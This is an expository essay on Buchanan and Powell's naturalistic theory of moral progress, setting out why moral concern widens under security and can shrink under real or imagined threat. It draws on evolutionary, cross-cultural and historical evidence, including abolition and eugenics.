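# Buchanan and Powell's theory of moral progress: why moral concern widens and how it can shrink again

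## The evolutionary case against wide moral concern, and the 2015 reply

Moral progress is improvement in moral beliefs, in conduct and in the institutions that shape both. The usual examples are the abolition of slavery, votes for women and laws against cruelty to animals. As Buchanan and Powell (2019) recall in *Précis of the Evolution of Moral Progress*, the idea was central to liberal political thought from the Enlightenment through the nineteenth century, but philosophers today seldom use it. Allen Buchanan, a political philosopher, and Russell Powell, a philosopher of biology, revived the idea to ask whether human evolution limits moral progress. They published a first answer in the journal *Ethics* in 2015, added their own theory there in 2016, and developed both in a 2018 book.

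In *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, Buchanan and Powell use the term "moral progress" more strictly than most people do. In what they call the robust sense, progress must either improve people's moral capacities (sympathy, moral reasoning, concepts such as that of a right) or come about through the use of those capacities. When the emperor Caracalla extended Roman citizenship to all free men under Rome's rule in 212, perhaps to raise taxes and find soldiers, that was progress only in a weaker sense. If a change in climate wiped out a deadly parasite, the world would be morally better, but they would not call that moral progress, because no human motive played a part in it.

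The moral progress discussed here is a change in who has moral standing. A being has moral standing if it counts morally in its own right, not merely because somebody owns it or has a use for it. An inclusivist morality rejects group-based limits on moral standing, such as race, nation or (in its fullest form) species, and does not make outsiders' standing depend on how useful or dangerous they are. An exclusivist morality reserves full moral concern for members of one's own group. Buchanan and Powell do not treat every widening as a gain. They think it is a mistake, for example, to grant moral standing to sacred objects at the expense of beings who can suffer.

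### How morality could have evolved for insiders only

The case for pessimism begins with the ancestral environment, the conditions in which human moral capacities evolved. Humans then lived in small, scattered bands of hunter-gatherers, in the middle and late Pleistocene, the epoch of ice ages that ended about 12,000 years ago. In their fourth chapter, Buchanan and Powell assemble the standard account from the work of anthropologists, biologists and psychologists. On this account, humans began hunting large and dangerous animals such as mammoths some 400,000 years ago, at close range and with stone-tipped wooden spears. Nobody could do this alone, and hunters had no reason to join the next hunt if one dominant individual took all the meat, as a dominant chimpanzee would. Bands that shared the kill evenly therefore hunted better, and norms of sharing spread. Hunter-gatherers in recent times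 have enforced such norms with ridicule, ostracism and occasionally execution.

Enforcement is also hard to explain, because punishing a cheat disadvantages the punisher but benefits the whole band. Within a band, natural selection should therefore favour those who leave the punishing to others. Many theorists conclude that punishment could evolve only through selection between groups, as bands with more altruists and punishers displaced bands with fewer. In their models, this force appears strong enough only where groups often fight and kill each other. On this reasoning, since all known societies punish, late Pleistocene bands must have had frequent lethal conflict. Generosity to outsiders would then have weakened a band much as freeloading did from inside. Selection would have favoured people who cared for their own band and met strangers with calculation, indifference or violence.

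Researchers disagree about how much Pleistocene bands fought. Buchanan and Powell conceded in 2018 that nobody had found direct evidence of war, such as a cave painting of a battle or a skeleton with a spear point lodged in it, from the period in which morality probably emerged. The anthropologist Raymond Kelly dates war proper to the rise of farming and thinks that spears had made earlier raids too risky. The philosopher of biology Kim Sterelny doubts that the Pleistocene was free of war, but thinks that cooperation came first and made war possible. Buchanan and Powell lean towards early conflict mainly because of psychological evidence, such as the finding that children favour their own group from about the age of three.

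That is weak evidence for a claim about the deep past, since a bias that appears early in childhood could still be historically recent or partly learned. Clarke (2019), in *The Space Between*, objects that Buchanan and Powell accept too much of a story about men who hunt and fight, and asks why they do not consider a wholly cultural origin for morality. Lewens (2019), in *The Progress of Moral Evolution*, also finds tensions in their use of the ancestral environment. Such criticism is less damaging because, in their main argument, they grant the standard account and deny only that pessimism follows from it. They also mention trade, intermarriage and alliances between distant bands, which are hard to reconcile with a fixed hostility to outsiders.

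### What the pessimists conclude

Buchanan and Powell use the word "evoconservative" for someone who argues from this history that wide moral concern is unreachable, unstable or already at its limit. Most scientists who accept the standard account do not draw that conclusion. The evoconservatives Buchanan and Powell name include the philosopher Stephen Asma, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, the political theorists Francis Fukuyama and Larry Arnhart, the judge Richard Posner, and the law professors Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner.

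This literature contains three claims that are not always clearly separated. The strongest is that inclusivist morality can only be an aspiration, because human sympathy is too narrow for people to live by it. Asma writes that moral emotions "cannot stretch indefinitely to cover the massive domain of strangers". A more moderate claim is that inclusivist practices may arise but will not last, because tribal loyalties will wear them down. The third is that moral concern has already widened about as far as it can. Similarly, Goldsmith and Eric Posner argue that citizens feel too little for foreigners to sustain a legal order of equal rights beyond the nation-state.

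Haidt is harder to classify, because his suggestion that love within groups "may be the most we can accomplish" is about love, and people can treat strangers justly without loving them. Buchanan and Powell accept, with qualifications, that attempts at inclusion will meet resistance from evolved tendencies, but they add that this warning doesn't help a reformer assess any particular reform. Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu, who are not conservatives, share the pessimistic premise and call for biomedical enhancement of human moral capacities.

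### The anomaly

Buchanan and Powell answer this argument with four features of present-day morality, which they call the inclusivist anomaly. First, many people now believe that cruelty wrongs the animal itself, and legislators have banned blood sports, restricted experiments on animals and paid for less painful slaughter. Second, many also hold that moral norms are universal, so that what is permissible for one person is permissible for another unless they differ in some relevant way, and that race, sex and religion are not relevant differences. The third feature is the culture of human rights, according to which every human being has claims against their own government regardless of local law. The fourth is moral standing for those who can neither help nor harm others, such as people with severe disabilities. Many countries spend heavily on the legal rights of people with such disabilities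 even when money is short.

All four conflict with what Buchanan and Powell call strategic morality, a bargain among those able to benefit or hurt one another. Thomas Hobbes and, more recently, David Gauthier defended versions of it, and the standard account would predict this sort of morality.

The evidence varies in strength. Costly laws that override commercial interests are hard to explain by self-interest. Survey answers in favour of racial equality are weaker evidence because they demand less of people, and Buchanan and Powell acknowledge that implicit prejudice remains pervasive. They also cite a charity's index for 2013 in which close to half the people surveyed worldwide had helped a stranger, but a stranger may well belong to the helper's own group.

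### Five evolutionary explanations

Adaptation in the ancestral environment is the easiest explanation of wide moral concern to rule out. A Pleistocene band that respected animals would have gone short of meat and hides, and one that extended its norms to all outsiders would have been vulnerable to bands that did not do the same.

Inclusion may now benefit those who practice it, though, in which case it is no longer an anomaly. The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued in *The Ethical Project* (2011) that ethics began as a way to remedy failures of altruism, which caused trouble in small bands, and that wider concern continues this work. Trade gave bands a reason to heed the wishes of outsiders. Today, Kitcher thinks, the poor and oppressed can retaliate so violently that gross inequality cannot last.

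Buchanan (2012), in *The Open-ended Normativity of the Ethical*, had already found a gap in this argument. Remedying a failure of altruism is different from avoiding the trouble it causes. While every member of a band can credibly threaten to stop cooperating, the band can avoid the trouble only by remedying the failure. Once a ruling group can put down the trouble by force, it no longer needs to remedy the failure, and the world's richest people have been very good at insulating themselves from the harmful effects of inequality. Kitcher (2012), in *Afterthoughts*, defended the picture of early equality with studies of the !Kung, hunter-gatherers of southern Africa, and called the unequal millennia since a distortion of the original project. But the gap Buchanan found appears only after equality has ended, so defending early equality does not close it.

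Concern for animals is even harder for Kitcher to explain. He suggests that domestication has made animals members of an enlarged cooperative society, but pigs cannot retaliate, and people still benefit from using them without restraint. Buchanan and Powell observe that even if Kitcher were right, evoconservatives would gain little, because the limits on moral concern would depend on circumstances that people can change.

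A costly signal is a trait, such as the peacock's tail, that attracts mates because only a vigorous animal can sustain it. Lavish altruism might advertise vigour in the same way. Buchanan and Powell discuss this idea only briefly. They say its defenders would have to show that concern for outsiders attracts enough mates to outweigh its disadvantages, and that it spread for this reason. This is a fair demand for evidence, but it doesn't refute the idea.

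Buchanan and Powell discuss by-products in more detail. These are side effects of traits that selection favoured. Their main example is the female spotted hyena, whose greatly enlarged clitoris is a side effect of the testosterone behind her aggression. If inclusion were a side effect of evolved capacities for following norms or taking another's perspective, it should have appeared when those capacities did. But humans had them for tens or hundreds of thousands of years before more than a few people showed anything like today's inclusivist morality, and many people still lack it. This delay is strong evidence against any account on which inclusion follows automatically.

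This objection is weaker if wide moral concern is a side effect that needed a trigger. Buchanan and Powell grant that a trait may not appear until long after it becomes possible, when the environment is right, but they reply that nobody has identified the missing factor in this case. Their own 2016 theory suggests one, because it holds that people develop exclusivist or inclusivist moralities depending on signs of threat. They deny that this makes inclusion a by-product, though a critic could fairly answer that little difference remains between the two views.

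Charles Darwin proposed a looser account, in which people reason that they should extend sympathy to fellow citizens they don't know as tribes unite into nations. After that, he wrote, only an artificial barrier keeps their sympathy from reaching all nations and races. Buchanan and Powell object that this makes inclusion possible but not likely. It also doesn't explain why some populations capable of reasoning became inclusivist and others did not.

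Evolved responses can also misfire in surroundings they did not evolve for. Children who grow up together on Israeli kibbutzim seldom marry one another, apparently because being raised together triggers an aversion to incest, even though they are not siblings. Modern media might likewise trigger empathy suited to life in a small band by making distant suffering feel close. But closeness does not guarantee sympathy. In the Rwandan genocide, most killers were within arm's reach of their victims, and many were their neighbours. Buchanan and Powell also argue that today's equality could not be a misfire of hunter-gatherer equality, which held mainly among the men of a single band.

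The remaining evolutionary explanation is selection among cultures. Calling a norm fitter because it has spread explains nothing unless one can identify the conditions that favoured it. People tend to copy the majority and prestigious people, which helps explain how a common norm becomes more common, but not how inclusivist norms first became common or why so many people found them persuasive.

The argument works by elimination, so it is only as good as its list of candidates. Several of those fail because they lack evidence rather than because anything contradicts them. The argument does succeed against the idea that the standard account already explains present-day morality.

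### Open-ended normativity: an explanation or a label?

Buchanan and Powell argue that the evolutionary explanations leave out open-ended normativity, the human capacity to reflect on moral norms and revise them, even when doing so reduces reproductive success. This capacity applies to rules of conduct and to the prior question of who has moral standing. Abolitionists, for instance, arranged public events where freed slaves displayed their powers of reasoning, which challenged the belief on which whites had based their exclusion. The capacity is not supernatural, but Buchanan and Powell doubt that selection for any particular moral content can account for it.

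Buchanan and Powell answer the charge that inclusion is only an aspiration by pointing out that people already practise it, imperfectly, through laws and institutions that cost money. People keep every moral norm imperfectly, including the one against lying. Buchanan and Powell answer the claim that moral concern has reached its limit by pointing to the modern state, whose citizens extend consideration to millions of fellow citizens they will never meet. Parochial altruism does not easily explain even this, and a theory that concern can extend this far but not beyond the border would be harder still to defend.

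Their answer on durability is the weakest of the three. They see no evidence that inclusivist institutions are heading for collapse, and they note that the modern state and the global market are just as recent. They also cite Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson's models, in which punishment can stabilise almost any norm, whether or not it benefits the group. This defeats the prediction that inclusion must fail. But punishment could stabilise an exclusivist norm just as well, so the models give no reason to expect inclusion to endure.

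Buchanan and Powell's objections to Peter Singer apply equally to any attempt to explain wider moral concern by a bare capacity for revising norms. Singer, a philosopher, credits the "expanding circle" of moral concern to reason. They object that reasoning is far older than inclusivist morality, that societies differ in inclusiveness without differing in their capacity to reason, and that people often reason their way to exclusion. In the American South, for example, white people who met an evidently intelligent Black person would attribute that intelligence to white ancestry and keep their general belief about Black people. Buchanan and Powell's complaint against Darwin, that a general capacity makes inclusion possible without making it likely, also applies to a bare capacity for revising norms. Lewens thinks Darwin is closer to their view than they may realise.

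Buchanan and Powell largely admit this. They write that they do not yet have a good account of the conditions under which people use the capacity effectively, and they leave that task to later chapters. To supply the missing cause, the philosopher Andres Luco proposes that objective moral facts help bring about progressive changes. Open-ended normativity by itself is therefore closer to a label than an explanation. It names a capacity that an adequate explanation must include, and the record of revised norms is good evidence that this capacity exists.

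Buchanan and Powell overreach when they contend that no evolutionary explanation could reveal tight constraints on people's capacity to revise their morals, because "by definition the capacity is, like language and reason, open-ended". A definition cannot settle how far people are able to revise their morals. Elsewhere in the same chapter, they infer that humanity is far from the outer limits of inclusion, but their argument supports only what they then grant, that nobody can yet know how tightly evolution constrains us.

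### Sauer's objection

Sauer (2019), in *Butchering Benevolence*, argues that Buchanan and Powell concede too much. By 2016 they had added that inclusivist attitudes are a "luxury good" that flourishes only where life is reasonably safe and prosperous. But wider moral concern matters most where poverty and violent conflict are widespread, and on their own account people there are psychologically unable to develop it. Evoconservatives would then be right about the places where wider concern is most needed.

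The premises don't fully support the conclusion. Evoconservatives blame narrow moral concern on human nature, which is the same everywhere, while Buchanan and Powell blame it on conditions that people can improve. Sauer allows that the circularity can be broken, provided that something other than inclusivist attitudes starts the improvement. The practical difficulty is still real, and Sauer offers two ways around it.

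One way to widen moral concern is to work on emotions that are easier to change than empathy. What disgusts people varies greatly between cultures and can change fast. Sauer thinks the decline of disgust at homosexuality and interracial marriage did more to reduce discrimination than any growth of sympathy. But if disgust is that malleable, demagogues can redirect it as easily as reformers can. The other way is to build institutions that don't depend on good motives. Markets lead millions of strangers to cooperate without caring about one another, and elections tie politicians' ambition to the interests of a majority.

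Buchanan and Powell's *Reply to Comments* (2019) answers Clarke, Lewens and the other contributors to a symposium in another journal. It concedes some points and maintains the core thesis, but its summary does not list Sauer's objection among the criticisms. Their book partly answers Sauer because it already recommends institutions that "economize on sympathy", so on that point the two sides are closer than he suggests. Buchanan and Powell would add that peace resting on incentives alone is not moral progress in the robust sense, though it may prepare the ground for it. Sauer could reply that this distinction matters little to the victims of violence. The more serious problem with markets is that they reward people for cooperating with those who have something to offer. Infants, severely disabled people and farm animals have nothing to trade, and they are the ones for whom people now show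 a concern that strategic morality could not explain.

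## The 2016 theory: exclusion as a conditional response to threat

In *Toward a naturalistic theory of moral progress* (2016), Buchanan and Powell argued that people develop an exclusivist morality when they detect signs in their surroundings that other groups are a threat. They proposed that this might explain why some societies used their capacity for revising norms to become inclusive and others did not. They developed the argument in chapter 6 of the 2018 book.

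Buchanan and Powell model their theory on the water flea. Some species grow spines and helmets only if they detect chemical traces of predators in the water where they develop. Armour slows a flea down and uses energy, so a flea in safe water does better without it. Biologists call this adaptive plasticity, an evolved ability to develop different traits depending on cues in the environment. A lineage with this ability can suit more environments than one with a fixed trait.

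Buchanan and Powell compare exclusivist morality to the armour, with threat cues in place of the predator's chemicals. These cues are signs that in the past reliably accompanied attack, exploitation, competition for resources or disease from other groups. People respond to them with distrust, antipathy and aggression toward outsiders. This hostility deprives a band of possible trade, marriages and alliances with its neighbours, and makes mutually destructive fights more likely. A band that could be hostile in bad times and friendly in good ones would therefore have done better than one that was always hostile.

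Humans differ in that they also learn about outsiders from one another. This spares them dangerous trial and error, but it also means they can respond to a threat that does not exist, a possibility that becomes central to Buchanan and Powell's account of moral decline. Culture can also redraw the boundary between groups, leading people to treat a minority in their own society as outsiders.

According to Buchanan and Powell, three conditions commonly favoured exclusion in the ancestral environment:

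- Scattered groups competed for scarce resources, and they produced so little that sharing with outsiders was dangerously expensive.
- No markets or security arrangements helped groups to deal with one another peacefully.
- Outsiders might carry infections to which the band had little immunity, or might join the band and take without contributing.

For a flexible response to evolve, bands must also have met the opposite circumstances often enough for friendliness to be advantageous. Buchanan and Powell infer this from trade, intermarriage and alliances among hunter-gatherers. They add that their reply to the evoconservatives would still hold if they were wrong about this, because it requires only that humans have a flexible capacity, whether or not natural selection favoured it as such. This is a fair point, but the much weaker fallback position would refute only the claim that humans are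 "hard-wired" for exclusion. It gives no reason to expect threat, rather than something else, to govern how people respond. Any forecast that security will widen moral concern and fear will narrow it requires the stronger theory or separate evidence.

### Why safety is not enough

Buchanan and Powell call the mechanism a "toggle", but they note that inclusion comes in degrees and that a morality can be inclusive in one respect and exclusive in another. They suggest that some readers may prefer to think of a dial, or of a plant that adjusts its growth to the angle of the sunlight.

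Becoming less exclusionary does not by itself make a morality inclusivist. Bands at peace with their neighbours would mostly have valued them as useful partners, which is different from granting them moral standing. People also favour their own group when they feel no hostility to anyone else. In laboratory studies they do so even when the groups are temporary and meaningless. Buchanan and Powell think this favouritism is older than hostility to outsiders and varies less between cultures. They cite the social psychologist Marilynn Brewer, who warns that a lack of trust easily becomes active distrust.

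Low threat is therefore necessary for inclusivist morality but not sufficient. Inclusivist morality also depends on whether people have incentives to cooperate with strangers, whether transport and communication connect them to other groups, and whether they get better at moral reasoning and at taking other people's perspectives. For this reason Buchanan and Powell deny that they are environmental determinists, even though they call inclusivist morality a luxury good.

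Moralities can also outlast the conditions that produced them. Scotch-Irish herders settled much of the American South and brought a culture of honour with them. In lawless country, where animals are easy to steal, a reputation for violent retaliation deters thieves. The culture changed slowly even in the twentieth century, when it arguably no longer suited its surroundings. Such delays are plausible, but they make the theory harder to test, since its defenders can always say that a safe society with an exclusivist morality has not adjusted yet.

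### Were early humans solitary or rivals?

Nobody has direct evidence of how the earliest humans lived, so Buchanan and Powell consider two possibilities. In the first, humans started out disposed to help everybody, and culture later narrowed that disposition. Early humans may have lived in families of one or two generations that rarely met anyone else. Since almost everyone a person met would have been a relative, helping everybody would have carried no penalty. Once groups grew and met more often, indiscriminate helpers would have lost out to groups whose cultures distinguished sharply between "us" and "them".

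Alternatively, humans lived in competing groups from the start and were always selective about whom they helped. Groups that could restrain their hostility would then have gained as opportunities for trade, marriage and alliance increased.

A comparison with other apes favours the second possibility. When two closely related species share a trait, biologists usually infer that their common ancestor had it too, because otherwise it must have arisen twice. Humans, chimpanzees and bonobos all live in groups, while the more distantly related orangutans are fairly solitary. Hostility between groups is harder to trace, because humans are equally closely related to chimpanzees, which raid and kill their neighbours, and to bonobos, which are comparatively peaceful.

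Buchanan and Powell use anatomy to decide whether the common ancestor was more like a chimpanzee or a bonobo. Bonobos have features typical of domesticated animals, such as smaller teeth and shorter faces, which seem to be a by-product of selection against aggression. Bonobos therefore probably became peaceful after they separated from chimpanzees, in a habitat where food was plentiful and stayed in one place. The common ancestor was probably more like a chimpanzee.

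This inference partly supports the evoconservatives, since it implies that rivalry between groups is very old. Bonobos are also not an example of plasticity. Their ancestors became peaceful through inherited change over many generations, whereas the theory requires individuals who can become either open or hostile. But the case against the evoconservatives does not depend on the apes. Humans are capable of both responses whether culture narrowed an original openness or moderated an original hostility.

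### The evidence from disease and markets

Buchanan and Powell rely mainly on a comparison of countries as evidence for the role of infection. In *Parasite-stress promotes in-group assortative sociality*, the biologists Fincher and Thornhill (2012) began from the fact that immunity is often local. Neighbouring villages in Sudan, for example, have different defences against the same family of parasites. A stranger may therefore carry an infection that local people cannot fight. Fincher and Thornhill reasoned that people should stay close to home, favour their own group and avoid outsiders where disease is common, but that the benefits of contact should outweigh the risk where it is rare.

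They measured disease by combining the years of healthy life each country lost to 28 infectious diseases in 2002 with the prevalence of diseases that people catch from one another. They measured family loyalty with five questions from the World Values Survey in 72 countries. Their index of religious practice drew on about 344,000 people in 95 countries. They also compared American states, using 15 years of disease reports. Family ties and religiosity were stronger where disease was more common, even after they controlled for economic development and civil liberties.

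Buchanan and Powell present this as evidence that bias toward one's own group develops when people detect signs of infection as they grow up. The study does not show that, because Fincher and Thornhill compared averages for countries and states and did not follow anybody's development. They also measured attachment to family and religion, which can be strong without any hostility to outsiders. Some of the earlier research they review comes closer to showing it. People who feel vulnerable to disease score higher on scales of xenophobia, and experimenters can raise the scores by reminding people of disease. But a reaction to a reminder is immediate, so it does not show that the bias develops as people grow up, in the way that a flea grows its armour.

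The evidence on markets comes from Joseph Henrich and colleagues, who published experiments with the ultimatum game in 2010. As Buchanan and Powell describe the game, one player offers a stranger a share of a sum of money in a single encounter. The stranger has stated in advance which offers they will accept, and if the offer is too low, neither player gets anything. People from societies with developed markets were much more likely to offer a fair share than people from societies without them, who had few qualms about making extremely unequal offers. Buchanan and Powell conclude that the way people treat strangers depends on the institutions they live with.

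These results are good evidence against a fixed indifference to strangers, but they support the theory of threat only weakly. The stranger in the game is not dangerous and may belong to the player's own people. A player who fears that an offer will be rejected also has a selfish reason to be generous. The title of Henrich's paper names religion and community size alongside markets, but Buchanan and Powell discuss only markets. They explain the results by arguing that norms of fairness spread through cultural selection in market societies. If so, the players had learned a norm, and the experiment reveals little about an evolved response to danger.

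### How the disease claim has fared

Comparisons between countries are easy to misread because countries are not independent of one another. Belgium and the Netherlands share ancestry, climate and history, so they are not two separate tests of a theory. Infectious disease is also more common in the tropics, so it correlates with many other things that vary with latitude. Similar indirect links produce a correlation between chocolate consumption and Nobel prizes.

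Bromham, Hua and colleagues (2018), in *Parasites and politics*, reanalysed published data for 50 countries, controlling for shared ancestry and distance between countries. The links between disease and authoritarianism, and between disease and democracy, became weak or disappeared. Disease still helped explain collectivism, religiosity and traditionalism, but no better than climate, population size or measures of biodiversity did.

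The data on traditionalism came from a survey of 30 countries that Joshua Tybur and colleagues published in 2016. According to Bromham and colleagues, Tybur's team thought that disease favours rituals and rules that limit infection. That claim is about conformity within a group, so even a sound correlation would not show that disease makes people reject outsiders.

Weak government may explain much of what Fincher and Thornhill attributed to disease. Hruschka and Henrich (2013), in *Institutions, Parasites and the Persistence of In-group Preferences*, proposed that people depend on family and friends where roads, schools, hospitals and courts work badly. They tested this with three measures of in-group preference, including Fincher and Thornhill's measure of family ties, each covering 71 to 121 countries. Before any adjustment, disease correlated with all three (0.37 to 0.64). Once they allowed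 for world region and the quality of government, the standardised coefficients for disease fell to between −0.01 and 0.14, and none was statistically significant. More effective government still predicted weaker in-group preference on all three measures. When they also allowed for each country's main religion, government no longer predicted family ties but still predicted the other two measures.

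To check that government was the cause, Hruschka and Henrich used death rates among early European colonists. Colonists settled where they were likely to survive and built more effective institutions there, so these death rates help to predict the quality of government today. The check works only if the death rates are linked to in-group preference solely through government. That assumption is questionable because disease caused many of these deaths and, according to the theory being tested, disease directly shapes in-group preference. Their comparison of disease with government is more convincing than this attempt to establish the cause.

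Other results are also unfavourable. *Behavioral Immune System and Ingroup Derogation* cites research that found a negative correlation between disease and in-group preference within Africa. *Ecological Threats and Cultural Systems* reports that neither epidemics nor natural disasters predict collectivism.

Researchers also disagree about whom the fear of infection makes people avoid. *Distrust As a Disease Avoidance Strategy* reports that people who are keen to avoid disease trust everyone less, though one of its studies found an additional effect on their views of immigrants. *Pathogen Threat and In-group Cooperation* lists experiments in which signs of age, obesity, facial birthmarks and disability set off the same wariness. Since every group includes people with these characteristics, fear of infection may narrow moral concern without turning people against outsiders in particular. It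 could weaken concern for disabled people, and Buchanan and Powell count such concern among the clearest signs of inclusivist morality.

The largest recent test went against the theory's prediction about strangers. Sun, Spadaro and colleagues (2026), in *Interpersonal value regulates infection-risky social contact across 61 societies*, randomly assigned 42,756 people to imagine their closest friend, an acquaintance, a stranger or somebody they intensely disliked. Participants rated how comfortable they would be with contact that could spread germs, such as drinking from the same bottle. In every society, people were more comfortable with those whose welfare they valued more.

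In places with a long history of disease, people were less comfortable around friends and acquaintances, but there was no robust difference for strangers or enemies. Fincher and Thornhill's theory predicts that such a history should make people especially wary of strangers. Sun and colleagues suggest that people avoid close contact with strangers even where disease is rare, because they gain little from it. People have more to gain from contact with a friend, so the level of risk can change their decision. The study is a limited test of moral exclusion because participants only imagined the contact, a stranger need not be a foreigner, and somebody who refuses to share a bottle with another person may still respect that person's rights.

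### What would damage the wider theory

Together these results seriously weaken the claim that infection is a major cause of hostility toward outsiders. Buchanan and Powell could drop that claim and keep the rest of their theory, because infection is only one of several threat cues, along with violence, scarcity and the lack of institutions for peaceful exchange. They could even cite Hruschka and Henrich's main result in support, since effective courts and public services provide some of the security that ancestral bands lacked.

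However, this result fits the theory only loosely, because it concerns loyalty to relatives, friends and compatriots, the part of exclusivist morality that Buchanan and Powell expected to vary least. Yet Hruschka and Henrich cite a study of hypothetical choices in which the probability of lying in court to help a friend ranged from 5% in some populations to 70% in others. Either favouritism is more flexible than Buchanan and Powell believe, or these surveys measure something their theory doesn't cover.

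A more direct test would compare people who grew up amid war or scarcity with people from the same culture who grew up in safety. If the first group were no more hostile to outsiders, that would be strong evidence against the wider theory. The theory would also need revision if present danger explained all of the difference, because exclusion would then be more like a passing fear than a trait formed during development, such as the water flea's armour.

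The distinction affects how quickly moral concern might shrink or recover. If people mainly respond to present danger, a crisis could narrow their concern within weeks, and it might widen again when the crisis ended. If they develop a lasting disposition while growing up, both changes could take a generation. Buchanan and Powell admit that nobody knows the developmental pathway and say that their theory requires only that a reasonably reliable one exists. That assumption is enough for an argument against fixed human nature, but not for predicting how fast a reversal would happen.

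### Where do safe conditions come from?

In a review of the book, the philosophers Michael Brownstein and Daniel Kelly (2019) call the theory arguably the most persuasive naturalistic account of moral progress so far. They mainly criticise Buchanan and Powell for explaining how people respond to favourable conditions while dismissing theories of cultural evolution, which they consider best suited to explain how those conditions arose. These theories concern the norms, skills and institutions that people pass on, and why some spread while others disappear. Brownstein and Kelly argue that the success of British abolitionism, though it may look sudden, depended on norms and informal institutions that had accumulated over thousands of generations.

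Buchanan and Powell reject such theories, which they think neglect moral reflection. Brownstein and Kelly reply that cultural evolutionists already allow for reflection through what they call guided variation, in which people deliberately devise new norms and selection then affects which ones last. This is a strong reply, particularly since Buchanan and Powell themselves appeal to cultural selection to explain the market experiments. But it does not answer Buchanan and Powell's other objection, that such theories have yet to identify what favoured inclusivist norms over their rivals.

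Brownstein and Kelly also see no reason to limit the term "moral progress" to changes that come from explicit reasoning, though even the book's robust sense of the term covers somewhat more than such changes.

They also worry that the book contrasts inclusive virtue too sharply with exclusive vice. Attachments to family, friends and neighbourhood are part of a good life, and the large states and global markets that helped spread inclusivist values may have weakened these attachments. They cite a study of more than 1.5 million people in 166 countries, which found that strong social relationships are "virtually necessary" for high happiness. They describe this point as closer to a caution than an objection, which seems right, since parents can love their own children most without denying that other children have moral standing. Still, inclusion may not last if people who blame it for the loss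 of their communities stop supporting it.

Brownstein and Kelly were surprised that the book did not discuss climate change more. Climate change threatens the material security of much of the world's population, and the disasters and upheavals it brings could make conditions seem even harsher than they are. If Buchanan and Powell are right about how people respond to threat, this could lead to a spiral of moral regression.

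## The 2018 book: why moral gains need security and how they are lost

In their 2018 book, Buchanan and Powell draw three hypotheses about history from their account of threat. The first is that inclusivist morality is a luxury good, likely to be widespread and stable only where people have overcome the harsh conditions of the ancestral environment. The second is that moral gains can erode if those conditions return, or if enough people believe that they have. The third is that ordinary mental biases and bad sources of information can create this belief when it is false, especially if powerful people benefit from spreading it. The luxury good idea was already in the 2016 article. The book sets out all three together and devotes chapter 7 to the second and third.

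### What abolition needed besides prosperity

Buchanan and Powell use the British campaign against slavery to show that security and wealth are not enough for moral progress. Britain around 1800 was richer and safer than it had ever been, which fits the first hypothesis. But it was still one of the world's leading slave-trading nations until Parliament banned the trade in 1807.

Abolitionists arranged public events where freed slaves spoke, and paid for books and articles in which former slaves argued their own case. They also had to rouse people who were not committed racists but preferred to ignore slavery, so they sent artists onto slave ships under false pretences to draw the conditions below deck, and distributed copies widely. Because congregations trusted their clergy, abolitionists gave ministers ready-made sermons. Opponents predicted that freed slaves would attack their former masters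 and that emancipation would ruin the economy. Both predictions were threat cues, and Buchanan and Powell think they may have mattered as much as outright racism.

The campaign relied on the printing press and on a sharp rise in literacy in the preceding decades. Freedom of expression allowed abolitionists to publish, and because the government responded to public opinion, changing people's minds could change the law. Christian belief motivated many abolitionists, but Christians had also defended slavery, so Buchanan and Powell look to these other conditions to explain the change.

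The example adds a role for learning facts about people, which a theory of threat lacks. A reader who learned from a freed slave's book that its author could reason was no safer for knowing it. But Britain had all these conditions at once, so this single case cannot show which of them were necessary.

### How false alarms arise

The anthropologist Lawrence Hirschfeld found that very young children sort people into groups and assume that everyone in a group shares a hidden essence that determines how they behave. He concludes that racism can build on this habit, not that children are born racist. The philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie describes a related error, in which people tend to conclude that a whole group of outsiders is dangerous when one member does something dangerous. They seldom generalise this way from an outsider's good deed.

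Children also attribute essences to animal species, so their view of human groups might be a side effect of how they think about living things. Buchanan and Powell reply that people would then generalise from good behaviour as readily as from bad, when in fact bad behaviour prompts more generalising. They explain this difference by the consequences of two kinds of mistake in the ancestral environment. A band that wrongly trusted a dangerous stranger might die, while a band that wrongly avoided a harmless one lost only a chance to trade. Natural selection would therefore have favoured too much suspicion over too little.

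Buchanan and Powell give no formula, but invented numbers can illustrate how this works. Suppose that trusting a dangerous stranger causes a loss of 100 and avoiding a harmless one causes a loss of 5. If the chance of danger is *p*, the average loss is 100*p* from trust and 5(1 − *p*) from avoidance. Avoidance causes the smaller average loss once *p* exceeds 5/105, or about 4.8%. A person who thinks that 2% of strangers are dangerous does better to trust them. Propaganda that raises this estimate to 6% makes avoidance the better choice, although the person still believes that 94% of strangers are harmless.

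If the loss from a missed exchange is 50, the threshold rises to 50/150, or 33%, and the same propaganda doesn't make avoidance the better choice. Good policing could also raise the threshold. If it reduced the loss from misplaced trust from 100 to 20, and the loss from a missed exchange were still 5, avoidance would be the better choice only when the risk was above 20%.

This assumes that people respond to the risks they face now. If their suspicion reflects the risks of the Pleistocene instead, they may remain easy to frighten however much they gain from strangers. The calculation also explains only why people avoid strangers. Attacking them is itself dangerous, so persecution needs some further explanation.

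### Eugenics as a case of regression

According to Buchanan and Powell, leaders can bring about regression by starting conflicts that destroy peaceful institutions and make life harsh, or by persuading people that life is already harsh. They can also undermine the ideas that support inclusion. For example, a manual for schoolteachers in Nazi Germany told them to teach the Golden Rule but to explain that it applied only to racial comrades.

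The book's case study is eugenics, a movement of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries that sought to control who had children. Eugenicists included liberals and conservatives, but most blamed poverty, crime and drunkenness on inherited defects, and thought that people with these defects were having more children than everyone else. In their view, charity and the welfare state were making this worse, and civilisation would collapse unless something changed soon.

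Eugenicists' rhetoric matched several of the threats that Buchanan and Powell attribute to the ancestral environment. Eugenicists described bad heredity as a disease that spread from parent to child. They compared the people who carried it to vermin and to sewage in the water supply, and called them "useless eaters". The American Eugenics Society's *Eugenics Catechism* of 1926 calculated what it would cost the public if one family, the Jukes, kept having children. Others forecast a return to primitive scarcity. Eugenicists argued that this emergency justified overriding individual rights, just as a plague justifies quarantine.

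Eugenics supports the hypothesis about false belief better than the one about real hardship, because it flourished in some of the world's richest and safest countries. It also shows that the conditions behind abolition can help shrink moral concern, since eugenicists used print, literacy and public respect for experts just as abolitionists had.

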